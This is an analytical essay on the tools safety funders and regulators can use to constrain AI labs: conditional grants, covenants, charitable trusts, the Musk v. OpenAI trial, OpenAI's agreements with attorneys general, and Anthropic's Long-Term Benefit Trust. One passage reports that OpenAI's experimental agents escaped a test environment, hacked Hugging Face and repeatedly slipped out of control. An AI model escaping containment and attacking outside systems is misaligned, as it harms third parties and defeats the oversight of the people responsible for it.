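Suppose a funder offers a lab $30 million for outside safety tests on its next three models. The funder pays $10 million each time independent testers complete an agreed set of tests before release, and one missed test ends the grant. The table compares the unpaid part with yearly budgets of $150 million, which Brockman thought OpenAI could use in 2018, and $10 billion.

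| Next model | Already paid | Unpaid | Share of a $150 million budget | Share of a $10 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $30 million | 20% | 0.3% |
| Second | $10 million | $20 million | 13% | 0.2% |
| Third | $20 million | $10 million | 7% | 0.1% |
| Fourth | $30 million | $0 | 0% | 0% |

If the lab refuses a test, it loses at most the unpaid part of the grant. By the fourth model, it loses nothing by skipping the tests, unless it hopes for another grant or worries about its reputation.

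The lab will also compare the money with what the tests cost it. If the tests delay each release by 30 days and a new model earns $100,000 a day, the delay costs $3 million, and the lab should accept it in return for $10 million. If the model earns $5 million a day, the delay costs $150 million, five times the whole $30 million grant.

The threat can be smaller than the unpaid part of the grant. A lab that expects to skip the tests on its third model loses only $10 million by skipping them on the second, because it did not expect to earn the last payment anyway. The lab may also doubt that the funder will withhold the money, especially if it pays for safety staff whom the funder wants to keep employed. If the lab thinks there is a 50% chance that the funder will pay anyway, its expected loss falls from $10 million to $5 million.

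The funder could keep more leverage by paying $2 million, then $8 million, then $20 million. But the lab would have to cover more of its early costs from other sources, and a lab that can easily do that needs the grant less.

### Why a lab can obey a restriction and change nothing

A purpose restriction has a different weakness, because money is fungible. If a restricted gift pays for work the recipient would have funded anyway, the recipient can spend the money it saves on whatever it likes.

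For example, a lab plans to spend $20 million of its own money on safety research, and a funder then gives it $10 million for safety research only. The lab can spend the gift as promised, cut its own contribution to $10 million and put the other $10 million into training a larger model. It has obeyed the restriction, and its safety spending is still $20 million. If the gift is R and the lab would have spent S anyway, the restriction guarantees extra safety spending of only

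max(0, R − S).

A gift of $30 million would therefore guarantee just $10 million of additional research.

A matching requirement doesn't necessarily increase safety spending. A lab that already planned to spend $20 million on safety can match a $10 million gift with $10 million of its own and still spend only $20 million in total. To raise the total to $30 million, the funder has to require the lab to spend the gift on top of its original $20 million. But a fast-growing lab would soon have spent more than $20 million anyway. A lab can also relabel other work as safety research, since some research on making models follow instructions also improves the product.

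Fungibility is one argument for Open Philanthropy's decision to give OpenAI general support instead of money for safety research. If OpenAI would have paid for much of the same research anyway, restricting the grant would have achieved little.

A condition that requires an action, such as an outside test, can avoid the problem only if the lab would not have taken the action anyway. Otherwise, the funder has again paid for nothing new.

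### Vague conditions and precise ones

A funder might ask a lab to "make adequate efforts" on safety. Almost any lab with a safety team could say it had complied, and a funder that disagreed would have to persuade a court that "adequate" meant something more. The funder may also hesitate to sue a lab it hopes to keep influencing.

A useful testing condition has to specify who tests the model, how much access they get, how long they have, what counts as a release and which models are covered. OpenAI's leaders gave conflicting accounts of whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review, and a grant condition covering "each new model" could easily lead to the same dispute. The simplest solution is probably for the testers to certify that they have finished, so that the funder only has to check for the certificate.

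A lab can also complete a test without acting on the result. In the example above, the lab could learn that a model was dangerous, release it and still collect $10 million. If the funder instead pays only for models that pass, the lab has a reason to argue for easy tests.

A drawback of precise conditions is that they go out of date. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, nobody could have written sensible terms for testing ChatGPT. A condition that named the dangers people expected then might have required only tests that no longer mattered.

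### Restricted gifts to art museums

Some evidence suggests that donor restrictions affect what managers do. In *Donor Governance and Financial Management in Prominent US Art Museums*, Yermack studied gifts whose donors had limited how managers could use them. Museums with strong donor restrictions shifted costs away from administration and toward programs. Restricted gifts also seemed to make the museums more stable, but gave managers less flexibility.

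Some of this effect is nearly automatic, since a gift reserved for exhibitions can't pay for the accounting department. But managers could have canceled it by moving unrestricted money into administration, and apparently they didn't fully do so. This counts against the most pessimistic view of fungibility. Alternatively, donors may attach more restrictions at museums that already spend heavily on programs.

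The result is only modestly encouraging for a safety funder. A donor who pays for an exhibition usually wants something the curators want too. At an AI lab, spending on "programs" would include training more powerful models, so the same shift could occur without making the lab more careful.

### Robertson v. Princeton

Princeton University and a donor's family had a long dispute over the restriction on a gift. In 1961, Marie Robertson, an heiress to the A&P supermarket fortune, gave $35 million for the graduate program of Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School, to train people for public service. According to Ollwerther, in *Robertson lawsuit settled*, the money went into a separate foundation with a board of seven. Princeton chose four directors and the family chose three.

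The family therefore had both a written purpose and permanent seats, but Princeton's four directors could outvote the family's three if they voted together. Marie's husband, Charles, was president of the board until shortly before his death in 1981. Princeton's president, Shirley Tilghman, later said that this kind of foundation works well while the original donor "is alive and can sit at the table".

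Charles and Marie's son William and other relatives sued in 2002. William opposed a plan to let Princeton's own investment company manage the foundation's assets, and said Princeton had spent $22 million on two buildings without the board's authorization. The family also argued that the school wasn't serious about preparing students for federal government jobs, particularly in international relations. They wanted to move the whole foundation to another institution.

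The two sides settled in December 2008, a month before the trial was due to start. Princeton dissolved the foundation and put its assets, then worth at least $700 million, in a fund that Princeton alone controlled but could use only for the original purpose. The family got $40 million for its legal costs and $50 million, plus interest, for a new charity that would prepare students for government service. With interest and Princeton's own uninsured legal costs, the settlement was expected to take about $125 million out of the foundation, more than three times the original gift.

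Both sides said they were satisfied. Princeton's lawyer said the settlement preserved the donors' intent, while William Robertson called it "more than a slap on the wrist". The family lost its seats, and the new charity received only about 7% of the foundation's value, but it would probably have received nothing without the restriction and the lawsuit.

The foundation's founding document also limited what the family could gain by dissolving it. Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008) notes that the assets would then have had to go to Princeton for the same graduate program. A safety funder that wants to be able to move its money should name a charity that the lab doesn't control to receive the assets on dissolution.

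The case lasted six years without a final ruling on how strictly a recipient must follow a donor's wishes, and most AI safety disputes would need to be resolved sooner than that.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

State attorneys general normally enforce a charity's purpose on behalf of the public. A donor who makes an outright gift usually has no right to sue just because the charity later disappoints them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Robertson settlement worried some charities because it might encourage more donors' heirs to sue.

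A donor has a better chance of enforcing the terms of a gift if the gift agreement gives them the right to do so, or if the gift created a charitable trust. In a charitable trust, the recipient accepts property with a duty to use it for a particular charitable purpose. According to Fortune (2025), whether a trust existed was crucial to Musk's case against OpenAI, because without one he would have had no standing to challenge its restructuring.

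A funder can complain to an attorney general but can't force one to act. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI (2026) stressed in a court brief that the California and Delaware attorneys general had reviewed its restructuring for more than a year, obtained changes and approved it.

### Musk's gifts and his lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Other reports give $44 million or $45 million, perhaps because they include indirect support after his direct donations stopped in 2017.

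Musk paused his donations that year while demanding more board seats and control of a planned for-profit OpenAI, effectively threatening to withhold the next installment. He had unusually strong leverage, since by his account he had provided most of OpenAI's cash. The threat still failed, evidently because the other founders valued control of the company more than his future gifts.

Musk told the jury that he left OpenAI in 2018 after the others decided to start a for-profit and wouldn't give him a fair share of it. But Altman and Brockman said that he had demanded control, stopped paying when they refused, and tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

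Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then in federal court that August. He made 26 claims in the federal case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed three that he had brought on behalf of OpenAI's nonprofit, because he had no standing to represent it.

In March 2025, the judge also refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's emails and gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she indicated that if they had, she would be inclined to stop the company from escaping the nonprofit's control. Musk might therefore have won such an order if he could have proved the terms of his gifts.

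The judge let the trust claim go to trial in January 2026. Musk said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge found the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

In January, Musk wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion. Three weeks before the trial, he asked instead for the money to go to the nonprofit, and for the court to remove Altman from its board and undo the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI objected that this was once again a claim on the nonprofit's behalf. It also pointed out that under section 5223 of California's Corporations Code, only a director, enough of a nonprofit's members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director. Musk, a former donor and former director, was none of these. He dropped his fraud claims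 just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*).

The jury found against Musk on May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation and three weeks of testimony, much of it about Altman's dismissal in 2023. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust. He argued that the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that it had created the for-profit in 2019. The jury found that Musk had known about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, three years before he filed the federal case (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*).

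The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the verdict "substantive" rather than technical, because the jury had found that Musk waited too long to sue. That is a fair description of why he lost, but it leaves open whether another donor could win a similar claim brought in time.

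Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California (The Decoder, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Whether Musk sued too late was a question of fact, and she said substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts are usually reluctant to overturn such findings.

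### What a written condition would have changed

If Musk and OpenAI had signed an agreement that stated the terms of his gifts and gave him the right to enforce them, he wouldn't have needed to use old emails to prove that a trust existed. The judge's decision in March 2025 might then have been much easier.

A written contract might not have saved Musk from the deadline for suing. California generally gives people four years to sue over a written contract. If the contract had prohibited any for-profit arm, OpenAI would have broken it in 2019 and Musk's time would have run out in 2023. A contract requiring OpenAI to cap investors' profits would have given him more time, since OpenAI removed the cap only in 2025. A funder can also require the lab to report any change of structure, so the funder knows when it has to act.

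The agreement could also have set the penalty. Musk's expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's gifts, roughly 3,500 times what he gave. Wazzan multiplied the for-profit company's value by the nonprofit's share, then took the portion he credited to Musk. A clause that simply returned the gift would have required OpenAI to repay $38 million, or 0.4% of Microsoft's 2023 investment. OpenAI could easily have afforded to break the condition and repay him. A return clause deters a lab only if the amount owed increases as the lab grows, and founders would be much less likely to sign that.

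Musk also might not have wanted a condition that OpenAI remain purely a nonprofit. In 2017 he was negotiating for control of a for-profit version.

### What conditions and directors can each do

A grant condition doesn't depend on winning a board vote. Karnofsky could not have made OpenAI test a model if the three founders had opposed him, but a signed agreement could have made it costly for them to refuse. The funder can enforce a condition for its own reasons, while a director has to act in the lab's interest. A funder can also attach the same condition to grants to several competing labs without putting anyone on two boards.

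A director can respond to issues nobody foresaw when the funder made the grant. No plausible grant condition would have covered Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund or his planned donation to Will Hurd's campaign. Directors can also question managers, vote on who runs the lab, and hear from worried executives, as OpenAI's directors did from Sutskever.

A board seat and a conditional grant can work together, but a director may learn that the lab skipped a required test and have no right to tell the funder. The grant agreement should therefore require the outside testers to report directly to the funder.

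A funder has the most bargaining power before it pays. It can use that power to make the first payment conditional on the lab adding the funder's right to designate a director to its charter or bylaws. The funder can then keep its seat after the last payment, provided that the lab can't remove the right without the funder's consent.

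## Covenants, veto rights and agreements with regulators

A funder loses most of the leverage from a conditional grant once it has paid. Lenders and investors face the same problem, so they ask for covenants, which are promises that remain binding after the money is paid. A safety funder could ask a lab for similar promises in return for a grant, a loan or an investment. However, the most detailed public example in AI is a long list of commitments that OpenAI made to regulators, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, in 2025.

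### How covenants work

An affirmative covenant requires a company to do something, such as let outsiders test each model, while a negative covenant forbids something, such as selling a subsidiary. Many negative covenants allow the action if the funder agrees, which gives the funder a consent right, or veto, over a list of decisions. Funders also often get information rights, such as regular accounts or advance notice of certain changes.

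If a borrower seriously breaks a covenant, the lender can usually declare a default and demand the whole loan back. An investor may have the right to sell its shares back to the company. Either can ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to do something or stop doing it.

The threat of having to repay a funder, as under a grant's return clause, deters a lab less as the lab grows. An injunction doesn't depend on how much the funder gave, so a covenant that a court will enforce by injunction could still constrain the lab years after the funder's share has become tiny. But the judge has to find the promise clear enough to enforce and, normally, that money couldn't make up for the harm of breaking it. The contract can say that money couldn't, and Delaware courts often give weight to such clauses.

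The legal force of a lab's promise also depends on which document contains it. In Delaware, an act that violates a company's certificate of incorporation is void. If a company only breaks a contract, the act often stands and the other side gets compensation.

A covenant, like a grant condition, binds a lab even when nobody from the funder is present when decisions are made, but it covers only what its drafters foresaw. The funder can also waive it, and a lab that wants to break a promise will usually ask for a waiver first. A funder that wants to stay on good terms with the lab may find it hard to refuse.

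### What philanthropic funders put in their contracts

For *Deal Structuring in Philanthropic Venture Capital Investments*, Scarlata and Alemany (2010) interviewed and then surveyed philanthropic venture capital funds in Europe and the United States. The funds tended to trust recipients that could not legally distribute profits and to act more like their partners than their supervisors. With recipients that could distribute profits, the funds wrote contracts much like those of ordinary venture capitalists.

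The ban on distributing a nonprofit's profits already gives donors some of the protection that covenants provide. This may help explain why Open Philanthropy's published terms with OpenAI, then a nonprofit, contained so few protections. But OpenAI added a for-profit company two years later. A funder that relies on a recipient's legal form needs at least one covenant that applies if the form changes.

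The Gates Foundation has used covenants with companies on a much larger scale. It buys shares in drug companies and lends to them for charitable purposes, and the companies promise to make the resulting products available at affordable prices to poor people in developing countries. In 2015, for example, it invested $52 million in CureVac, a German company that develops mRNA vaccines. Securities filings from companies including CureVac and BioNTech also describe the foundation's right to withdraw, under which a company that breaks its promises has to buy back the foundation's shares or find another buyer.

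Withdrawing lets the foundation recover its money but doesn't supply anyone with medicine. Some of its agreements therefore also give it a license to use the technology for charitable purposes if the company won't. A safety funder can't easily copy that, because a license to a dangerous model would give more people access to it.

There seems to be no public record of the Gates Foundation forcing a company to buy back the foundation's shares for breaking a promise on affordable access. This could mean that companies keep their promises, that the foundation settles disputes privately or that it rarely insists. It has pursued misuse of money, though. The foundation had put $100 million into a health fund run by Abraaj, a Dubai investment firm, and in 2017 it began asking where the unspent money was. It and other investors brought in forensic accountants, and US authorities later accused Abraaj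 of taking more than $230 million from the fund. It is much harder to check whether a lab has been careful enough than to check a bank balance.

### Google's promises to DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google never published a list of the board's members, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015. According to *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019), an article in the Economist's magazine *1843*, a written agreement backed the promise of an ethics board and would have given the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built.

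DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating with Google for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use. According to Olson's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), Google ended the talks in 2021, and a board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

Google may never have broken the written agreement, since DeepMind hadn't built artificial general intelligence, but outsiders can't tell because nobody has published the text. Even if Google did break it, it's unclear who would have sued. The founders had become Google employees, and investors such as Tallinn had sold their shares. DeepMind also depended on Google's money, and in 2019 its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. When a buyer makes promises to the company it is acquiring, someone outside the deal needs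 to be able to enforce them.

### A veto for Anthropic's investors

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation once gave investors something close to a veto. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that certain matters needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the one director whom the preferred shareholders elected. A separate, unpublished agreement listed those matters.

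On a board of five, the threshold meant four votes, because three directors are only 60%, which may be why it was set at 61%. If the investors' director objected, the other four all had to agree. On a board of seven, five of the other six had to agree. The investors' director could therefore block a decision only if other directors also objected.

A safety funder could ask for the same arrangement for safety decisions. Founders might accept it more readily than an absolute veto, since one unreasonable director couldn't stop everyone else. It would also have helped Karnofsky a little in 2018. With a 76% threshold on a board of four, he could have blocked any listed decision alone, although he couldn't have made the founders take precautions they didn't want.

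The rule no longer appears in Anthropic's certificate. The investors' director still has a say in issuing some new shares, and loops thinks an unpublished investors' agreement probably grants other powers. Anthropic must also notify the Long-Term Benefit Trust before certain major actions.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its 2025 conversion, which gave them far more bargaining power than a donor would have had. The official texts are the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, and Delaware's statement of no objection. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's conditions, which are largely the same as California's.

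| Kind of promise | Main terms in California | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duty | The company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security | No full definition of "safety and security" |
| Power to halt | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions or stop a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits | A separate contract sets out its approval right |
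| Consent | The nonprofit must approve changes to the company's mission, the sale of the company and most new shares that can elect directors | Applies only while the nonprofit keeps its special shares |
| Information | A public report every year; nonprofit directors available to meet the attorney general twice a year, and senior managers every quarter | Little detail on what the report must contain |
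| Notice | 21 days' warning before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for itself or a move out of California | Doesn't cover model releases or changes to safety policy |

If OpenAI's notice of a proposed change leaves out important facts, it doesn't count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. But the memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

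The nonprofit holds the consent rights, but by late 2026 nine of its 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by advocates. If those nine make up the company's whole board and vote the same way in both places, the nonprofit can refuse something the company wants only if the nine split 5–4 and both of the other nonprofit directors join the four opponents, which gives them six of the 11 votes.

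Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow ownership, those shareholders began with about 74% of the vote, so they would need roughly nine-tenths of their votes (66.7 / 74) to remove a director without the nonprofit's support. The nonprofit would choose the replacement. A director who blocked a very profitable release might still worry about being removed.

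OpenAI agreed that the company would publish the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, and use it to carry out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. Not For Private Gain argues that this promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

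### Who can enforce the promises

California's memorandum applies only to the attorney general and OpenAI, and it ends only if both agree in writing. They must take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine or other penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide on a remedy. The attorney general keeps every other legal power over charities.

In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Those beneficiaries can't sue under the agreements, and neither can a safety funder. OpenAI has also used the states' role against a private challenger, arguing that Musk was trying to "usurp" the attorneys general's authority by contesting the conversion (Swift, 2025, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*).

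Everyone else can only ask the attorneys general to act. In May 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). *OpenAI Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion and reports that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned stakes in Cerebras.

Unlike a funder, an attorney general can issue subpoenas and does not need to stay on good terms with the lab. But attorneys general have many other duties, and voters or governors can replace them with people who care less about AI. A later California attorney general could agree to end the memorandum.

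### The first year of the agreements

When OpenAI completed the conversion, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit".

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain, which reported the testimony, has no details of when or why. The committee existed before the agreements, so they may not have led to its requests. Still, this is better evidence on the decision test than exists for any of the safety-minded directors discussed earlier. It doesn't settle the objection test, because Kolter said the committee had met no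 resistance.

A far harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that the tests didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests three days later.

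The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but OpenAI hadn't released these models. Its authority also covers safety practices during development, so it could probably have demanded better containment, but only if someone had told it about the problem. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether anyone did. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff.

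OpenAI met at least one deadline. It had a year to add another director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and Paul Christiano's appointment in September met that requirement about six weeks early. As of that month, OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report.

Both states then used their ordinary legal powers. California subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, and Delaware also served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). On November 16, Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company. His complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem every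 major lab has found, and said it had dealt constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California brought the case under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, so it could have sued without the memorandum. It wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times. At one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the fines would total $400,000, which OpenAI could easily afford. A court might count violations differently and reach a far larger figure, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would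 probably matter more.

The dispute also shows that an information right may reveal little. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, and Bonta still needed subpoenas even though the company's managers had agreed to be available to his office every quarter.

### Three covenants a safety funder could ask for

A funder could start with a short set of promises:

1. The lab will not release a new frontier model until a named outside tester certifies that it has completed the agreed tests.
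2. The lab will give the funder 30 days' notice of any document that changes, replaces or narrows its safety policy.
3. The lab will not convert, merge or move control of its models to another legal entity without the funder's written consent.

A covenant is useful only if the funder can detect a breach, prove it and get a court to remedy it.

| Covenant | Can the funder observe a breach? | Can it prove one? | Can a court fix it? |
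|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Yes for a public release, rarely for internal use | Yes, if there is no certificate | Yes before release, and only partly afterwards |
| Notice of policy changes | Yes for published policies, no for private exceptions | Yes, by comparing dates and texts | Yes, by restoring the old policy for 30 days |
| Consent to new structures | Usually, since the main changes need public filings | Yes, if the covenant lists the changes | Yes before the change, with difficulty afterwards |

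Outside testing is realistic, since OpenAI has already agreed to some. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces its work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes rules for disputes and publication. A covenant would stop the lab from dropping such a program when it became inconvenient. If the lab released a model without the certificate the covenant required, a court could order it to withdraw the model from its own service, but couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.

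This covenant would miss incidents like the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped during a cybersecurity test. A promise to test more could have made things worse unless it also covered where and how the tests ran. Extending the covenant to internal use would help in principle, but outsiders would struggle to detect a breach. Even OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were behind the attack.

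The notice covenant needs its broad wording because a lab can publish a new safety policy without amending the old one. OpenAI did this in May 2026, when it left its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in place and published another one for complying with the law. The older policy involves working with outside testers, while under the new one OpenAI only "may solicit" outside input. A covenant that covered only amendments to the Preparedness Framework would not have required notice of the new policy.

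A notice requirement is fairly easy to enforce because the funder only has to show that a document appeared without notice. Showing whether a lab has followed its policy is much harder. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law with a new model, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a simpler complaint that anyone could check, saying OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

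The consent covenant is the most powerful of the three, and founders would resist it most. It would have applied to OpenAI's creation of a for-profit company in 2019 and that company's conversion in 2025. The funder would have to act quickly to enforce it, because a court can block a merger far more easily than it can undo one.

The lab's obvious response would be to buy a waiver. SoftBank made $10 billion conditional on OpenAI's conversion. If a funder that had given $30 million could have blocked the conversion, OpenAI could have offered that funder $300 million to agree and still come out $9.7 billion ahead. The funder might believe, perhaps correctly, that spending the $300 million elsewhere would do more for safety. But if the funder accepted, the covenant would have raised money without limiting what the lab did. A funder that wants the veto to last should give it to someone who can't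 accept payment for waiving it.

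## Trusts and foundations that appoint directors

A lab may be able to buy a waiver from a funder, but it has less to offer trustees who can't own its shares or take its profits. Anthropic has given such trustees the right to elect most of its directors. OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has an even broader right over the company's board, although the foundation also owns a large part of the company.

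### Why the power doesn't shrink

An ordinary shareholder's voting power depends on how many shares other people hold. If an investor owns 20% of a company and the company doubles its share count by selling new shares to others, the investor is left with 10%. A special share can avoid this dilution if the company's charter ties it to particular board seats. A trust whose single share elects four of seven directors will still elect four after the company sells a billion ordinary shares.

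A funder's right to appoint directors has the same advantage, but it usually covers one seat, and one director can seldom decide a vote. A trust can appoint a majority of the board and choose its own new trustees when old ones leave. But someone has to pick the first trustees, and founders and investors will usually want a way to undo the arrangement if the trustees behave badly.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

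Anthropic created the trust's Class T shares when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. Lawyers involved with the trust described the original plan in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The board has since grown to seven seats. Using the final prospectus for Anthropic's November stock market listing, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

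| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mostly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
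| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders choose them. If most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the split among Class A votes. The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. After that, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's Reuters article *Who controls powerful AI?*. That should make it harder to take over the board quickly.

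The design has protected Anthropic's board from its largest investors. Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the listing and Google 13.4%, yet neither can vote on general matters. Both also do business with Anthropic, and Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights their shares don't, such as a say in when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. There is no evidence that they have used these rights to press for anything. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the listing, and $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, so it could probably withstand a dispute with a supplier for now. But its longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion. A special share can't protect a lab from a supplier it can't do without, as OpenAI's board found with Microsoft in 2023.

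### Who can overrule the trust

On the day of Anthropic's listing, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when the company's mission and commercial interests conflict. Commentators disagree, partly because Anthropic changed the rules and partly because it kept some of them private for years.

Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article, the required majority would rise over time. The trust was a new kind of arrangement, and its designers wanted room to correct mistakes early. Critics replied that without knowing the details, nobody could tell whether the trustees could do anything the investors disliked.

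In early October 2026, loops examined the charter that applied before the listing and found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only with the trust's own consent and large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any power to remove the trust against its will must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. The charter also mentioned a private voting agreement, which might have limited whom the trust could appoint.

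Later that month Anthropic filed its registration statement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read it closely and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The founders can't do this alone with their 50.1% of the general vote, because that vote doesn't elect the trust's directors. Employees hold Class E stock, which carries a vote only on certain limited matters, apparently including this one.

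If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors can no longer remove the trust by themselves, which is a real improvement on the 2023 terms, but the chief executive's co-founders and staff can. A similar coalition defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when nearly all the employees had to threaten to resign to get Altman back. Anthropic's founders and employees could apparently win by voting. That would make the trust strong on the money test and much weaker on the objection test. Anthropic's employees might still side with the trustees in a dispute over safety, since many joined the company because of its mission.

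The trust's majority also depends on a seat it does not fully control. Zinner reports that one of the trust's four directors needs an additional approval. If that approval did not come and the seat stayed empty, the board would be split evenly between three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by the general vote.

Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share ending up with someone who doesn't support its mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, which Anthropic included to "preserve long-term flexibility". This safeguard is fairly weak because those provisions mostly require directors to balance several interests, and only large stockholders can sue if they don't.

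### What the trustees are told

The charter entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain important actions, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of Anthropic's shares. loops presumes that this gives the trust time to stop such a step through the directors it elects. Theo Francis reported in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, that the trust itself can block important decisions. Both examples of notice concern deals, so they would not help a trustee who was worried about a product launch.

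In announcing Ben Bernanke's appointment as a trustee, Anthropic described the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration statement denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions can be true if the trustees act as a check by appointing directors and giving advice, but this puts them one step further from the facts than the board. If managers told the board about half of the serious safety problems, and directors passed on half of what they heard, the trustees would learn of a quarter of the problems through the board. Anthropic also sends the trustees reports directly and asks for their advice on major decisions, so they don't rely only on directors for information.

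### Trustees who joined and left

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | Still serving |
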